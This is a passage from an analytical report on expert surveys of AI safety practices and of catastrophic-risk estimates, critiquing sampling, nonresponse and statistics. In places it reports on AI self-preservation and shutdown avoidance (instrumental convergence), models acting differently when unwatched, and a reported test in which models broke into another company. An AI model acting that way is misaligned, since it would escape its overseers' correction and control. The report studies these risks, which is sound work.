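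In the first round, panelists rated how desirable and how probable some developments were. Most (86%) considered robust global AI governance by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. The 2023 practices survey could have used a similar pair of questions to separate the practices experts wanted from those they expected companies to adopt.

The claims of consensus in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) are also weaker because they rest on few ratings. The paper reports a one-off survey on priorities for technical research on AI reliability and security, in which 53 of the 515 people invited took part. Participants rated research areas for importance (whether solving the main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). The researchers ranked the areas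 by multiplying the two average ratings.

The questionnaire listed 105 areas, and participants rated only those they knew. As a result, 29 areas received two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, and the researchers excluded them. They identified the strongest consensus by low variance, without a fixed cut-off, and listed five areas, including monitoring AI agents and detecting hidden capabilities. The averages for these five areas are each based on six to 16 ratings.

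One answer can change such a result greatly. Seven people rated the importance of security for systems with several interacting agents, and their ratings had an average of 4.57 and a variance of 0.29. Four of them must have answered 5 and three 4. If one of the 4s had been a 2, the variance would have been 1.24. The raters were also specialists who had chosen the topic themselves, and people may well think highly of their own field.

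O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional and acknowledge the small sample. Yet in their summary they recommend funding dangerous capability evaluations, partly because of "strong expert consensus". Three people rated evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and four rated those for cyberattacks. Neither area is among the five with the lowest variance. The survey is even less informative about other developer practices. It excluded research on auditing, and the seven people who rated data centre security disagreed widely about its importance and tractability.

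### Developer practices without a Delphi study

Delphi studies that rate audits, incident reporting or security at AI companies appear to be rare. Ojanen and colleagues found very few Delphi studies, if any, on specific AI governance mechanisms such as risk mitigation and transparency. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues still listed a Delphi study of how effective and tractable safeguards are as future work. The near-unanimous support for many practices therefore comes mainly from people who answered once, without seeing anyone else's reasons.

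Another round could hardly have increased agreement on the most popular practices, though it might have revealed objections that led some people to reconsider. It would have been more useful for statements that people misunderstood or found hard to judge. In 2023, it could have shown how the people who answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management would respond after an explanation, and why three people strongly disagreed with the statement on security standards.

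## Disagreement about the size of the risk

The panelists in the 2026 risk Delphi mostly agreed that developers should deal with AI risks, but they gave very different probabilities that those risks would end in catastrophe. Larger surveys of AI researchers and forecasters have found a similar spread. Each research team defines catastrophe differently and sets its own time limit, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

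### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest round. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026. The answers therefore predate OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

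The best-known question is about the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%. Some respondents gave answers as high as 100%, which pulls the mean well above the median.

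AI Impacts worded the question in three ways. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The researchers fall into four groups of about the same size, based on their estimates: 1% or less, between 1% and 10%, from 10% up to 25%, and 25% or more. The median alone does not show this spread.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The median doubled within about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

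The question combines human extinction with a future in which humans survive without power over their own affairs, so a respondent who answers 10% may consider extinction very unlikely and mostly fear the second outcome. The general version has no deadline, while one variant limits the period to 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the variants received similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for all but one, which had 10%. Respondents either expected any such disaster within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

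The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants made forecasts and spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high, and the gap hardly narrowed during the tournament.

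| Survey | Harm | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit in the general version | Median 10%, with the middle half between 1% and 25% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters |

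The tournament's two rows show how much the definition matters. The same experts considered a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity four times as likely as extinction. The 2026 risk Delphi used a far lower threshold still and covered only the next five years, so its averages can't confirm or contradict those in the table.

In late spring 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, draws on the panel to conclude that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds remain worrying. The institute's definition covers disasters that most people would survive. AI Impacts counts those only if they permanently disempower humanity, but it also counts a loss of human control that kills no one,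 which the institute does not. Someone could therefore consistently give a high probability for either question and a low one for the other.

Some of the disagreement about danger probably comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the institute's 2025 panel on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower.

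People who expect slower AI progress don't always give lower estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If superforecasters still consider extinction less likely than experts do, as they did in 2022, they can't all be basing that view on slow progress. They may instead expect people to notice the danger and respond, or doubt that very capable systems would turn against humans.

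### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind the different estimates. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academic machine learning researchers, and asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the share of respondents who agreed and the mean rating in each professional group.

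| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
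| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

(Field's abstract rounds the first figure to 78%.) The shares agreeing with the first and third statements, 77% and 43%, add up to 120%. If the same people rated both, at least a fifth of them thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and also that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to warrant concern.

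Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

These are clusters of beliefs, not groups of people. Field found them by connecting pairs of beliefs in a diagram if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Many respondents probably held some beliefs from each side. Safety researchers and people in industry differed by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, although this belief is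 central to the view of AI as an agent.

The same expectation is part of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results section, however, 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 16% or so must have known a little about it, so more than 21% had at least heard of it.

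Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated with agreeing that risks are overstated (−0.23).

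There were also very few safety researchers. All nine of their published means are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Even so few could affect a correlation if they were both the best informed and the most worried.

Field tried to change respondents' minds by giving each of them one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, because people can't learn much about a subject from five minutes of reading.

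### When a practice is worth its cost

People who disagree about a risk can agree on a precaution if it is cheap enough. In its simplest form, a practice is worth having when

probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the practice

Dividing the cost by the loss and by the share removed gives the lowest probability at which the practice pays for itself. Suppose that an AI system might cause a loss of $100 billion. An audit costs $5 million and removes 10% of the risk. It pays for itself above a probability of

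$5 million / ($100 billion × 0.10) = 0.0005, or 0.05%

A pause in development costs $5 billion and removes half of the risk. It pays only above

$5 billion / ($100 billion × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10%

These figures are invented, but they show what happens when four experts with very different estimates judge both measures.

| Expert's probability of the loss | Net benefit of the audit | Net benefit of the pause |
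|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | −$4.95 billion |
| 1% | $95 million | −$4.5 billion |
| 5% | $495 million | −$2.5 billion |
| 20% | $1.995 billion | $5 billion |

All four favour the audit, although the highest estimate is 200 times the lowest. Only the last favours the pause. A questionnaire would show them agreeing on the audit and divided on the pause, even though none of them had changed their view of the danger between the two questions.

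Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore matters only if the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and their overall spread can be misleading. In the AI Impacts survey, at least three quarters of respondents gave an estimate of 1% or more, far above the threshold for the audit. The threshold for the pause would have divided them almost in half, since 51% gave at least 10%. These figures are only an illustration, because respondents were estimating the probability of something much worse than a financial loss.

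When the risk is extinction, the argument seems to prove too much. If each of eight billion lives is valued at just $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and the same pause is worth its cost at a probability of about one in 800,000. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should then favour it. A reader commenting below Hanania's article similarly argues that chances of 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

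Yet many experts who take extinction seriously oppose a pause, so other parts of the formula must account for some of the disagreement. Opponents may include the cost of delaying cures and inventions, which could far exceed $5 billion. They may also expect less careful competitors to carry on, in which case a pause by one company might not reduce the risk and could even increase it.

The formula also requires the probability of harm without the practice, which surveys don't necessarily measure. Another comment on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict the technology. Similarly, an expert who expects companies to carry out audits might put the risk at 1%, but at 3% if nobody did. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 1% that audits are unnecessary. AI Impacts leaves respondents to make their own assumptions about future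 safeguards.

### Testing the cost argument

In the 2023 practices survey, pre-deployment risk assessments, audits and red teaming each had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents. All three cost little compared with training a powerful model. This fits reasonably well with what we would expect if cost determined how much experts agreed, which is that they would agree most on cheap practices and split over expensive ones.

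Notifying other labs before deployment takes little more than an email, yet it had the lowest mean score, 0.44. Pausing development when a company detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" scored 1.61, even though it could cost billions. Opinions on pausing also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 0.98 for notification.

The low score for notification is consistent with the formula if experts saw little benefit in it, since a practice that removes none of the risk isn't worth adopting, however easy it is. Alternatively, experts may have worried that notification would sacrifice secrecy or cause trouble with competition authorities. But people who worked at AGI labs, which would bear those harms, gave notification a mean score of 0.7, about the same as academics (0.8). Civil society gave the lowest score, 0.0. The groups were small, and Schuett and colleagues found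 none of these differences statistically significant, but the results don't support the idea that fear of commercial harm kept the score down.

The high score for pausing is better explained by the statement's wording, which proposed a pause if a company finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, rather than a pause now. Experts can agree on what to do in that event while disagreeing about whether it will ever happen.

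Take two experts who consider the $100 billion loss possible only if tests first reveal such capabilities. Both think that the loss would then have a probability of 50%. The sceptic gives the discovery a probability of 0.2%, and the worried expert 40%. Their overall estimates of the risk are:

0.2% × 50% = 0.1%

40% × 50% = 20%

But once the tests have revealed the capabilities, both sides face the same decision. A pause that removes half of the risk is worth 50% × $100 billion × 0.50 = $25 billion, five times its cost. The sceptic can fully support a pause, partly because they don't expect one to happen. The vague wording also made agreement easier.

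Researchers disagree much more about measures without such a condition. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the online publication Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost four in ten wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same poll, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping such work. Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and found little consensus within or between professional groups.

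These answers support the prediction that people disagree about demanding, unconditional measures, but they don't show that different estimates of the risk cause the disagreement. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and someone who expects large benefits has a reason to oppose slowing down AI whatever they think of the danger.

Differences between respondents' employers also fit the cost argument only in part. In 2023, people at AGI labs supported pausing less than everyone else did (a mean of 1.4 compared with 1.9), as the argument predicts, since their work would stop. But they were more supportive than others of avoiding capability jumps (0.9 compared with 0.4), which would also hold their companies back, and of letting other labs scrutinise their models (1.2 compared with 0.3 among academics and 0.2 in civil society). Again,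 none of these differences was statistically significant.

The argument is hard to refute because any score can be made to fit it by assuming a suitable cost or effect on the risk. A proper test would need each expert's own estimates of the cost, the effect and the probability of harm, and none of the practice surveys collected all three. The 2024 mitigations survey came closest. Its respondents judged whether each measure would work, but they did not estimate its cost or the probability of harm.

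### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

The cost argument assumes that experts weigh the same harm in the same way and differ only in their numerical estimates. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Harvard Law Review, 1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a kind of agreement that doesn't need a shared calculation. Judges who disagree about the foundations of law still have to decide cases together, and Sunstein argued that they often do so by agreeing on a result and a modest reason for it, while leaving the deeper questions unresolved.

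One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people believe humans have obligations to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine, but they can all support the same law. Sunstein saw this as more than a stopgap, because it lets people with little time deal with the matter in front of them and spares those who lose a case from hearing that their deepest convictions are wrong.

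Experts could likewise support red teaming for different reasons. One might worry that a model will deceive its operators, another that criminals will use it to write malware, and a third that it will treat job applicants unfairly, but all three would want outsiders to attack the model before release. Field's industry respondents leaned towards the view that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (3.50), and safety researchers leaned against it (2.57), but both groups agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

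However, Sunstein most admired agreements on a concrete outcome, such as when judges agree on who wins a case but leave the theory open. In the practice surveys, experts who endorse red teaming in general leave both the theory and the concrete outcome open. Sunstein also discussed agreements of this kind, such as a constitution that guarantees free speech without settling which speech it covers. They let people adopt a common text but postpone the dispute until someone has to apply the text.

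Experts who support red teaming for different reasons want it to test for different things. An expert who fears deception wants the red team to check whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. One who fears unfair hiring wants thousands of test applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the budget covers only one of these projects, their agreement on red teaming doesn't help them choose. They may even stop agreeing, because an expert who supported red teaming to make hiring fairer has no reason to pay for a red team that tests only for deception.

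There is also little evidence that respondents in 2023 had different reasons for their answers. Schuett and colleagues did not collect reasons, and most respondents worked on related problems at a small number of organisations. They may have shared a fairly complete theory of what could go wrong, which would explain their agreement. If so, experts who hold a different theory might not agree with them.

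A defender of Sunstein's view can reply that even incomplete agreement has value. A company that hires a red team has people, contracts and time in its release schedule for outside testing, and can later change what the team tests for. That is a good reason to start from agreed practices, as long as nobody assumes the agreement settles how to spend the money.

### How the answer scale changes the picture

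Surveys show more disagreement about risks than about practices partly because the questions take different forms. If one expert puts the probability of a risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, their answers differ by a factor of 200. On a five-point scale, both could "somewhat agree" that AI poses a serious risk, and the survey would record no difference between them.

If the AI Impacts respondents had rated statements about the probability of extinction or disempowerment, and had agreed with every statement consistent with their own estimate, the same beliefs would have produced very different agreement rates for different statements.

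| Statement | Share who would agree |
|---|---|
| The probability is at least 1% | 75% or more |
| The probability is at least 10% | 51% |
| The probability is at least 25% | 26% |

A researcher could report the same opinions as broad agreement or as an even split in the field, depending on whether they used only the first statement or only the second.

Conversely, experts who all strongly agree that companies should commission audits might name very different sums if asked how much a company should spend on them.

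Field's survey allows a comparison without this problem, because the same people rated every statement on the same five-point scale. Their answers were about equally spread out on the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (standard deviation 1.13) and the statement that such risks are overstated (1.19). The average answer was 3.92 for the first statement, which leans towards agreement, and 3.13 for the second, which is close to the midpoint. Most of the gap between 77% agreement with the first and 43% with the second therefore comes from this difference in averages, not from respondents being more divided over the second.

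Even when experts give probabilities, how much they appear to disagree depends on how researchers present the estimates. Hanania describes a chart from 2022 in which experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100% and were spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale. That scale puts 0.1% as far from 1% as 10% is from 100%, while on a linear scale the gap between 0.1% and 1% is barely visible. Hanania concludes from the newer AI Impacts figures that the field "can't agree on anything", but how much either gap matters in practice depends on the decision. The difference between 1% and 90% doesn't affect the invented audit, which has a threshold of 0.05%, and the difference between 0.1% and 1% doesn't affect the invented pause.

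Probability scales also have weaknesses. A precise number can make a respondent's vague feeling look like a precise judgement, and nobody can check estimates of an unprecedented event against past frequencies. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts survey team warns that expert opinion may not be accurate in such cases.

The survey's results on timing show how much wording can matter. The median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same. If two descriptions of almost the same event can produce answers 56 years apart, some of the spread in risk estimates probably also comes from respondents imagining different things.

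The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment, but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank space. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% before the event, three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, so the wording can explain only part of the gap. The ranges also hide some disagreement, because someone who puts the risk at 41% and someone who puts it at 59% both tick 40–60%.

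### Different people, different questions

The agreement on practices and the disagreement on risk come mostly from different groups of people. The 51 respondents to the 2023 practices survey did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey were mostly technical authors, whereas Schuett and colleagues had looked for specialists in safety and governance for the practices survey. It is therefore unknown whether the supporters of audits in the practices survey disagreed about risk as much as the AI Impacts respondents did.

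In Field's survey, safety researchers firmly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry respondents leaned slightly towards it. The practice surveys may have drawn mainly on people like the safety researchers. If so, a shared belief that the danger is serious could explain much of their respondents' agreement, and the cost argument and Sunstein's theory would have less to explain.

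In a few surveys, the same people answered both kinds of question. TIME (2024) reported that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey held a wide range of views on almost every question, yet agreed that research on AI safety should have a higher priority. Individual researchers also often combined hope with worry. According to AI Impacts, 68% of respondents thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone with both views has reason to support safety measures even while expecting good results.

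Field's respondents and the panel in the 2026 risk Delphi both provide evidence that people can agree that someone should act without agreeing on the size of the danger. The Delphi panel agreed on who is responsible but disagreed about probabilities. However, "prioritise safety research", "be concerned" and "developers are responsible" are all less specific than a duty to commission an audit or pause a training run, and respondents could endorse them with little consequence for themselves.

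The near-unanimity in 2023 is compatible with the spread of P(doom) estimates, because experts can agree on some safeguards while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. No one has tested whether experts at 1% and 50% want the same audit, with the same power to block a release. Researchers could find out by asking each expert, in a fairly short questionnaire, for the probability of a defined harm with and without a specific practice, and for the highest cost at which they would still support the practice.

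## Who was asked and who answered

The people who endorsed nearly every practice in 2023 were not a random sample of people who work on AI. The researchers decided who counted as an expert and whom to invite, and the people they invited decided whether to reply. Sceptics could have been missed at any of these points. The survey could reflect their views only if the invitation list included them and they replied.

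### How the researchers built their lists

For the 2023 practices survey, Schuett and colleagues chose sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation. They then added some experts who worked elsewhere. They judged expertise by people's publications and roles, but also considered availability and willingness to take part. People willing to respond to 50 statements about safety at AGI labs probably already thought the subject was important.

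The seven researchers who ran the survey call their respondents "an authoritative sample", but concede that they probably missed leading experts and that their list was "likely biased towards experts that were known to the author team". All seven worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose staff know many people in the field. They suggest that future surveys also include safety engineers, scholars of organisations, people from aviation and nuclear power, and early-career researchers.

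Uuk and colleagues compiled the 303 names for the 2024 mitigations survey from Google Scholar searches, papers they considered influential, recommendations from peers and their own professional networks. About 64% of the people on the list specialised in something other than AI safety, such as elections or discrimination, so it covered more kinds of knowledge than the 2023 list. But the two studies were not independent, because Noemi Dreksler worked on both and many of the measures that experts rated in 2024 came from the 2023 questionnaire.

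Most invitations to the thresholds survey went to the OECD's existing network, which left the organisers less room to favour people they knew. A public form opened the 2026 risk Delphi to people its organisers didn't know, but it may have attracted those who already cared most about the subject.

### What the published names show

Of the 51 respondents in 2023, 33 allowed the researchers to publish their names.

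| Affiliation given | Named respondents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| Universities | 10 |
| Think tanks, research institutes and funders | 7 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| Hugging Face | 1 |
| None | 3 |

Eight of the ten university researchers were at Oxford, Cambridge or Berkeley. One respondent worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI itself. No one listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, but employees of these companies may be among the 18 people who stayed anonymous. Twenty-five respondents said they worked at an AGI lab, but only 12 of the named respondents listed such an employer. Even if all three people without an affiliation worked at labs, about ten of the 18 anonymous respondents must have as well.

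At least 11 of the 25 lab employees therefore worked for a single company. Most of the named DeepMind staff are known for research on safety, ethics or governance, so their answers may not reflect the views of colleagues who build and sell products.

All the stated affiliations are with organisations based in the United States, Britain or Canada. The 2024 survey wasn't much broader, since only nine of its 76 respondents lived outside the United States, Britain and the European Union. Even if all nine had lived in China, they would be too few to show what Chinese experts think.

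The Unjournal's reviewers raised the same concern about the 2023 sample. The abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the possible over-representation of "safety-minded respondents" among the paper's main limitations. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes the first reviewer's reasoning that the sample may lean towards people who already favour strict safety norms, and that over 40% of respondents work at AGI labs.

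The share of respondents who worked at labs was in fact higher, at 25 of 51, or 49%. The paper's demographic table gives 43.9% because respondents could tick more than one sector, and the table divides by the 57 answers they gave. However, working at a lab does not imply favouring strict safety norms. Lab employees would have to follow the rules, which gives them a reason to resist some of them. The reviewer's concern is more convincing as a point about which lab employees the researchers invited.

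The second reviewer was more worried about the choice of statements and wanted an explicit criterion for including them. Pacchiardi and Reinstein disclose a minor conflict of interest in that evaluation. In August 2025, Reinstein called for a follow-up survey, "taking sample selection and question design more seriously".

### What the missing answers could change

Of the 92 people invited in 2023, 41 did not reply. Nobody knows what they think, but simple arithmetic limits how much they could change the result. Fifty respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment. If none of the 41 would have agreed, the agreement rate among everyone invited would be:

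50 / 92 ≈ 54%

If all of them would have agreed, it would be:

(50 + 41) / 92 = 91/92 ≈ 99%

The same bounds apply to the other six practices that 50 people endorsed, including third-party audits and red teaming. At least 47 of the 92 invited experts agreed with each of 16 of the 30 required statements, so a majority of those invited supported these 16 practices, whatever the others thought.

The 2024 survey gives much weaker guarantees, because only 76 of 303 people replied. About 69 respondents agreed that incident reporting would reduce disruption of critical sectors, so the bounds are:

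69 / 303 ≈ 23%

(69 + 227) / 303 = 296/303 ≈ 98%

Of the 76 respondents, 49 put third-party audits among their ten measures. Among everyone invited, the share who would do so could be anywhere from 16% to 91%, depending on how the people who didn't respond would have answered. Even if all 76 respondents had agreed, that would have guaranteed only 25% agreement among the people invited.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of people who did not answer, so it depends only on the response rate.

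| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 practices survey | 92 | 51 | 55% | 45 points |
| Thresholds survey, start | 379 | 166 | 44% | 56 points |
| Thresholds survey, last question | 379 | About 113 | 30% | 70 points |
| 2024 mitigations survey | 303 | 76 | 25% | 75 points |
| 2025 survey on research priorities | 515 | 53 | 10% | 90 points |

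The extremes are unlikely. Support for risk assessments would fall to 54% only if none of the 41 non-respondents agreed with a practice that the leading companies already followed. The researchers had chosen respondents and non-respondents by the same criteria, and often from the same organisations. Many people ignore surveys because they are busy, which has little to do with their opinion of audits.

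But some people probably didn't respond for reasons that affect the result. An expert who considers AGI a confused idea might ignore a survey about what "AGI labs" should do, and an employee of a lab might avoid saying what their employer should do. The next table shows how the overall agreement rate would change if non-respondents were less supportive.

| Agreement among non-respondents | Risk assessment, 2023 | Incident reporting for critical sectors, 2024 |
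|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 23% |
| 50% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 99% | 98% |

If half of the non-respondents agreed, about three quarters of the invited experts would still support risk assessments, but support would no longer be nearly unanimous. Incident reporting would keep its majority if at least about 37% of the non-respondents agreed.

Besides calculating bounds, researchers can check for nonresponse bias and try to reduce it. In a defence of its own survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts says it looked up demographic details of people who had not replied in 2023 and found that women were only about two thirds as likely to take part as the average person on the list. It also kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be the main ones to reply. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI put the risk of extinction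 or disempowerment at a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

Researchers who study safety practices can't easily run that last check, because they choose people who have already thought about the subject. They could instead compare early replies with those that arrived only after several reminders, since late respondents may resemble people who never reply. Schuett and colleagues sent extra reminders in the final three days but didn't report the late answers separately.

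### Industry's missing answers in 2024

Uuk and colleagues published the make-up of both their invitation list and their sample, which shows who was less likely to reply.

| Group | Share of those invited | Share of respondents | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17.2% | 7.9% | 12% |
| Academia | 37.6% | 40.8% | 27% |
| Non-profit organisations | 34.0% | 39.5% | 29% |
| Senior experts | 33.1% | 25.0% | 19% |
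| Junior experts | 11.9% | 18.4% | 39% |
| Residents of the United States | 54.1% | 40.8% | 19% |
| Residents of the United Kingdom | 15.5% | 22.4% | 36% |

Only about six of 52 invited industry experts took part. Uuk and colleagues tentatively suggest that the survey's results may reflect too little practical knowledge of implementation and lean towards theoretical or cautious views. They also think the people most worried about AI may have been keener to answer. The low response from senior experts and Americans also matters, since most leading developers are American.

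Restoring industry to its original share would not have changed the top results much. About 66 of the 76 respondents agreed that third-party audits would reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In the worst case, all six industry respondents were among the ten who did not agree, which would leave agreement at 66 of 70, or 94%, among everyone else. Giving industry 17.2% of the weight would then produce:

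0.828 × 94% + 0.172 × 0% ≈ 78%

That is nine points below the published 87%, and the true effect would almost certainly be smaller. The calculation assumes that the six resembled the roughly 46 industry experts who did not reply.

The two surveys also provide a rough check on each other. Lab employees made up nearly half of the 2023 sample, while industry as a whole made up 8% of the 2024 sample. Audits and pre-deployment risk assessments were popular in both, so their popularity does not depend on how large a share of respondents came from industry.

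### Why confidence intervals don't help

The charts in the 2023 paper show a 95% confidence interval around each mean. For third-party audits, which had a mean of 1.80, it runs from roughly 1.7 to 1.9. Such an interval describes how much the mean would vary if researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the same size from a large population. Schuett and colleagues picked people they considered knowledgeable rather than sampling at random.

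Suppose 1,000 people work on AI governance and 70% of them support some practice. A research team invites only people from its own circle, where support is 95%. If 50 of them answer, the team will report about 95%, plus or minus six points. With 500 answers from the same circle, the margin shrinks to two points. Neither interval includes the true figure of 70%, even though the larger survey appears more precise.

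If readers care only about the 92 people on the list, the usual formula for the intervals also overstates the uncertainty from sampling, because more than half of them replied. If the 51 respondents had been selected at random from the 92, the correct intervals would be about a third narrower than the published ones. But the respondents chose whether to reply, and the bounds are a better guide to the uncertainty this creates.

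### Did lab employees agree more?

One of the paper's key findings, for which the evidence is poor, is that people from AGI labs agreed with the statements more than others did. Schuett and colleagues report average scores of 1.54 for lab employees, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They call the difference between lab employees and each of the other groups statistically significant (p < 0.001) and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly.

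The researchers used a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. Ties count as half. The result, U, can't exceed the number of pairs. According to the paper's discussion, the survey had 25 lab employees and 13 academics, so the maximum is:

25 × 13 = 325

The paper reports a U of 325,295. The researchers must have compared individual ratings, of which each person gave up to 50, as though each rating came from a different person. That raises the maximum to:

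(25 × 50) × (13 × 50) = 812,500

Treating ratings this way exaggerates how much evidence there is. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" can contribute dozens of high ratings that all reflect one person's habits. A few such people in the lab group could produce a very small p-value even if lab employees in general were no more supportive than academics. A sounder test would use each person's average rating, or a model that accounts for each person's tendency to agree.

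The reported U for civil society, 1,106,715, can't be right even on these terms. The paper lists 13 members for that group too, so the maximum is again 812,500. A U of 1,106,715 would require at least 18 members who each rated every statement. The number may be a misprint or belong to another comparison.

The group sizes are also inconsistent. In the appendix, academia and civil society have 11 members each, not 13, and the published averages fit the smaller number. For example, academics' mean score for third-party audits was 1.82. 20/11 rounds to this figure, but no whole number divided by 13 does. The researchers probably left out or reassigned people who had ticked several sectors. The appendix also compares lab employees with "everyone else", but the second group has only 22 members, so the comparison omits four of the 51 respondents.

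More seriously, the averages in the appendix don't match those in the text. Averaging each group's means for the 50 statements in the appendix gives about 1.42 for lab employees, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. On these figures, academics were at least as supportive as lab employees. Different ways of sorting people into sectors can't explain the discrepancy for the labs, because that group has 25 members in both the text and the appendix. The researchers withheld the demographic data to protect respondents' anonymity, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The claim that lab employees agreed more is therefore unreliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

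Scores for individual statements suggest that the groups differed in what they liked, not in how much they liked safety practices overall.

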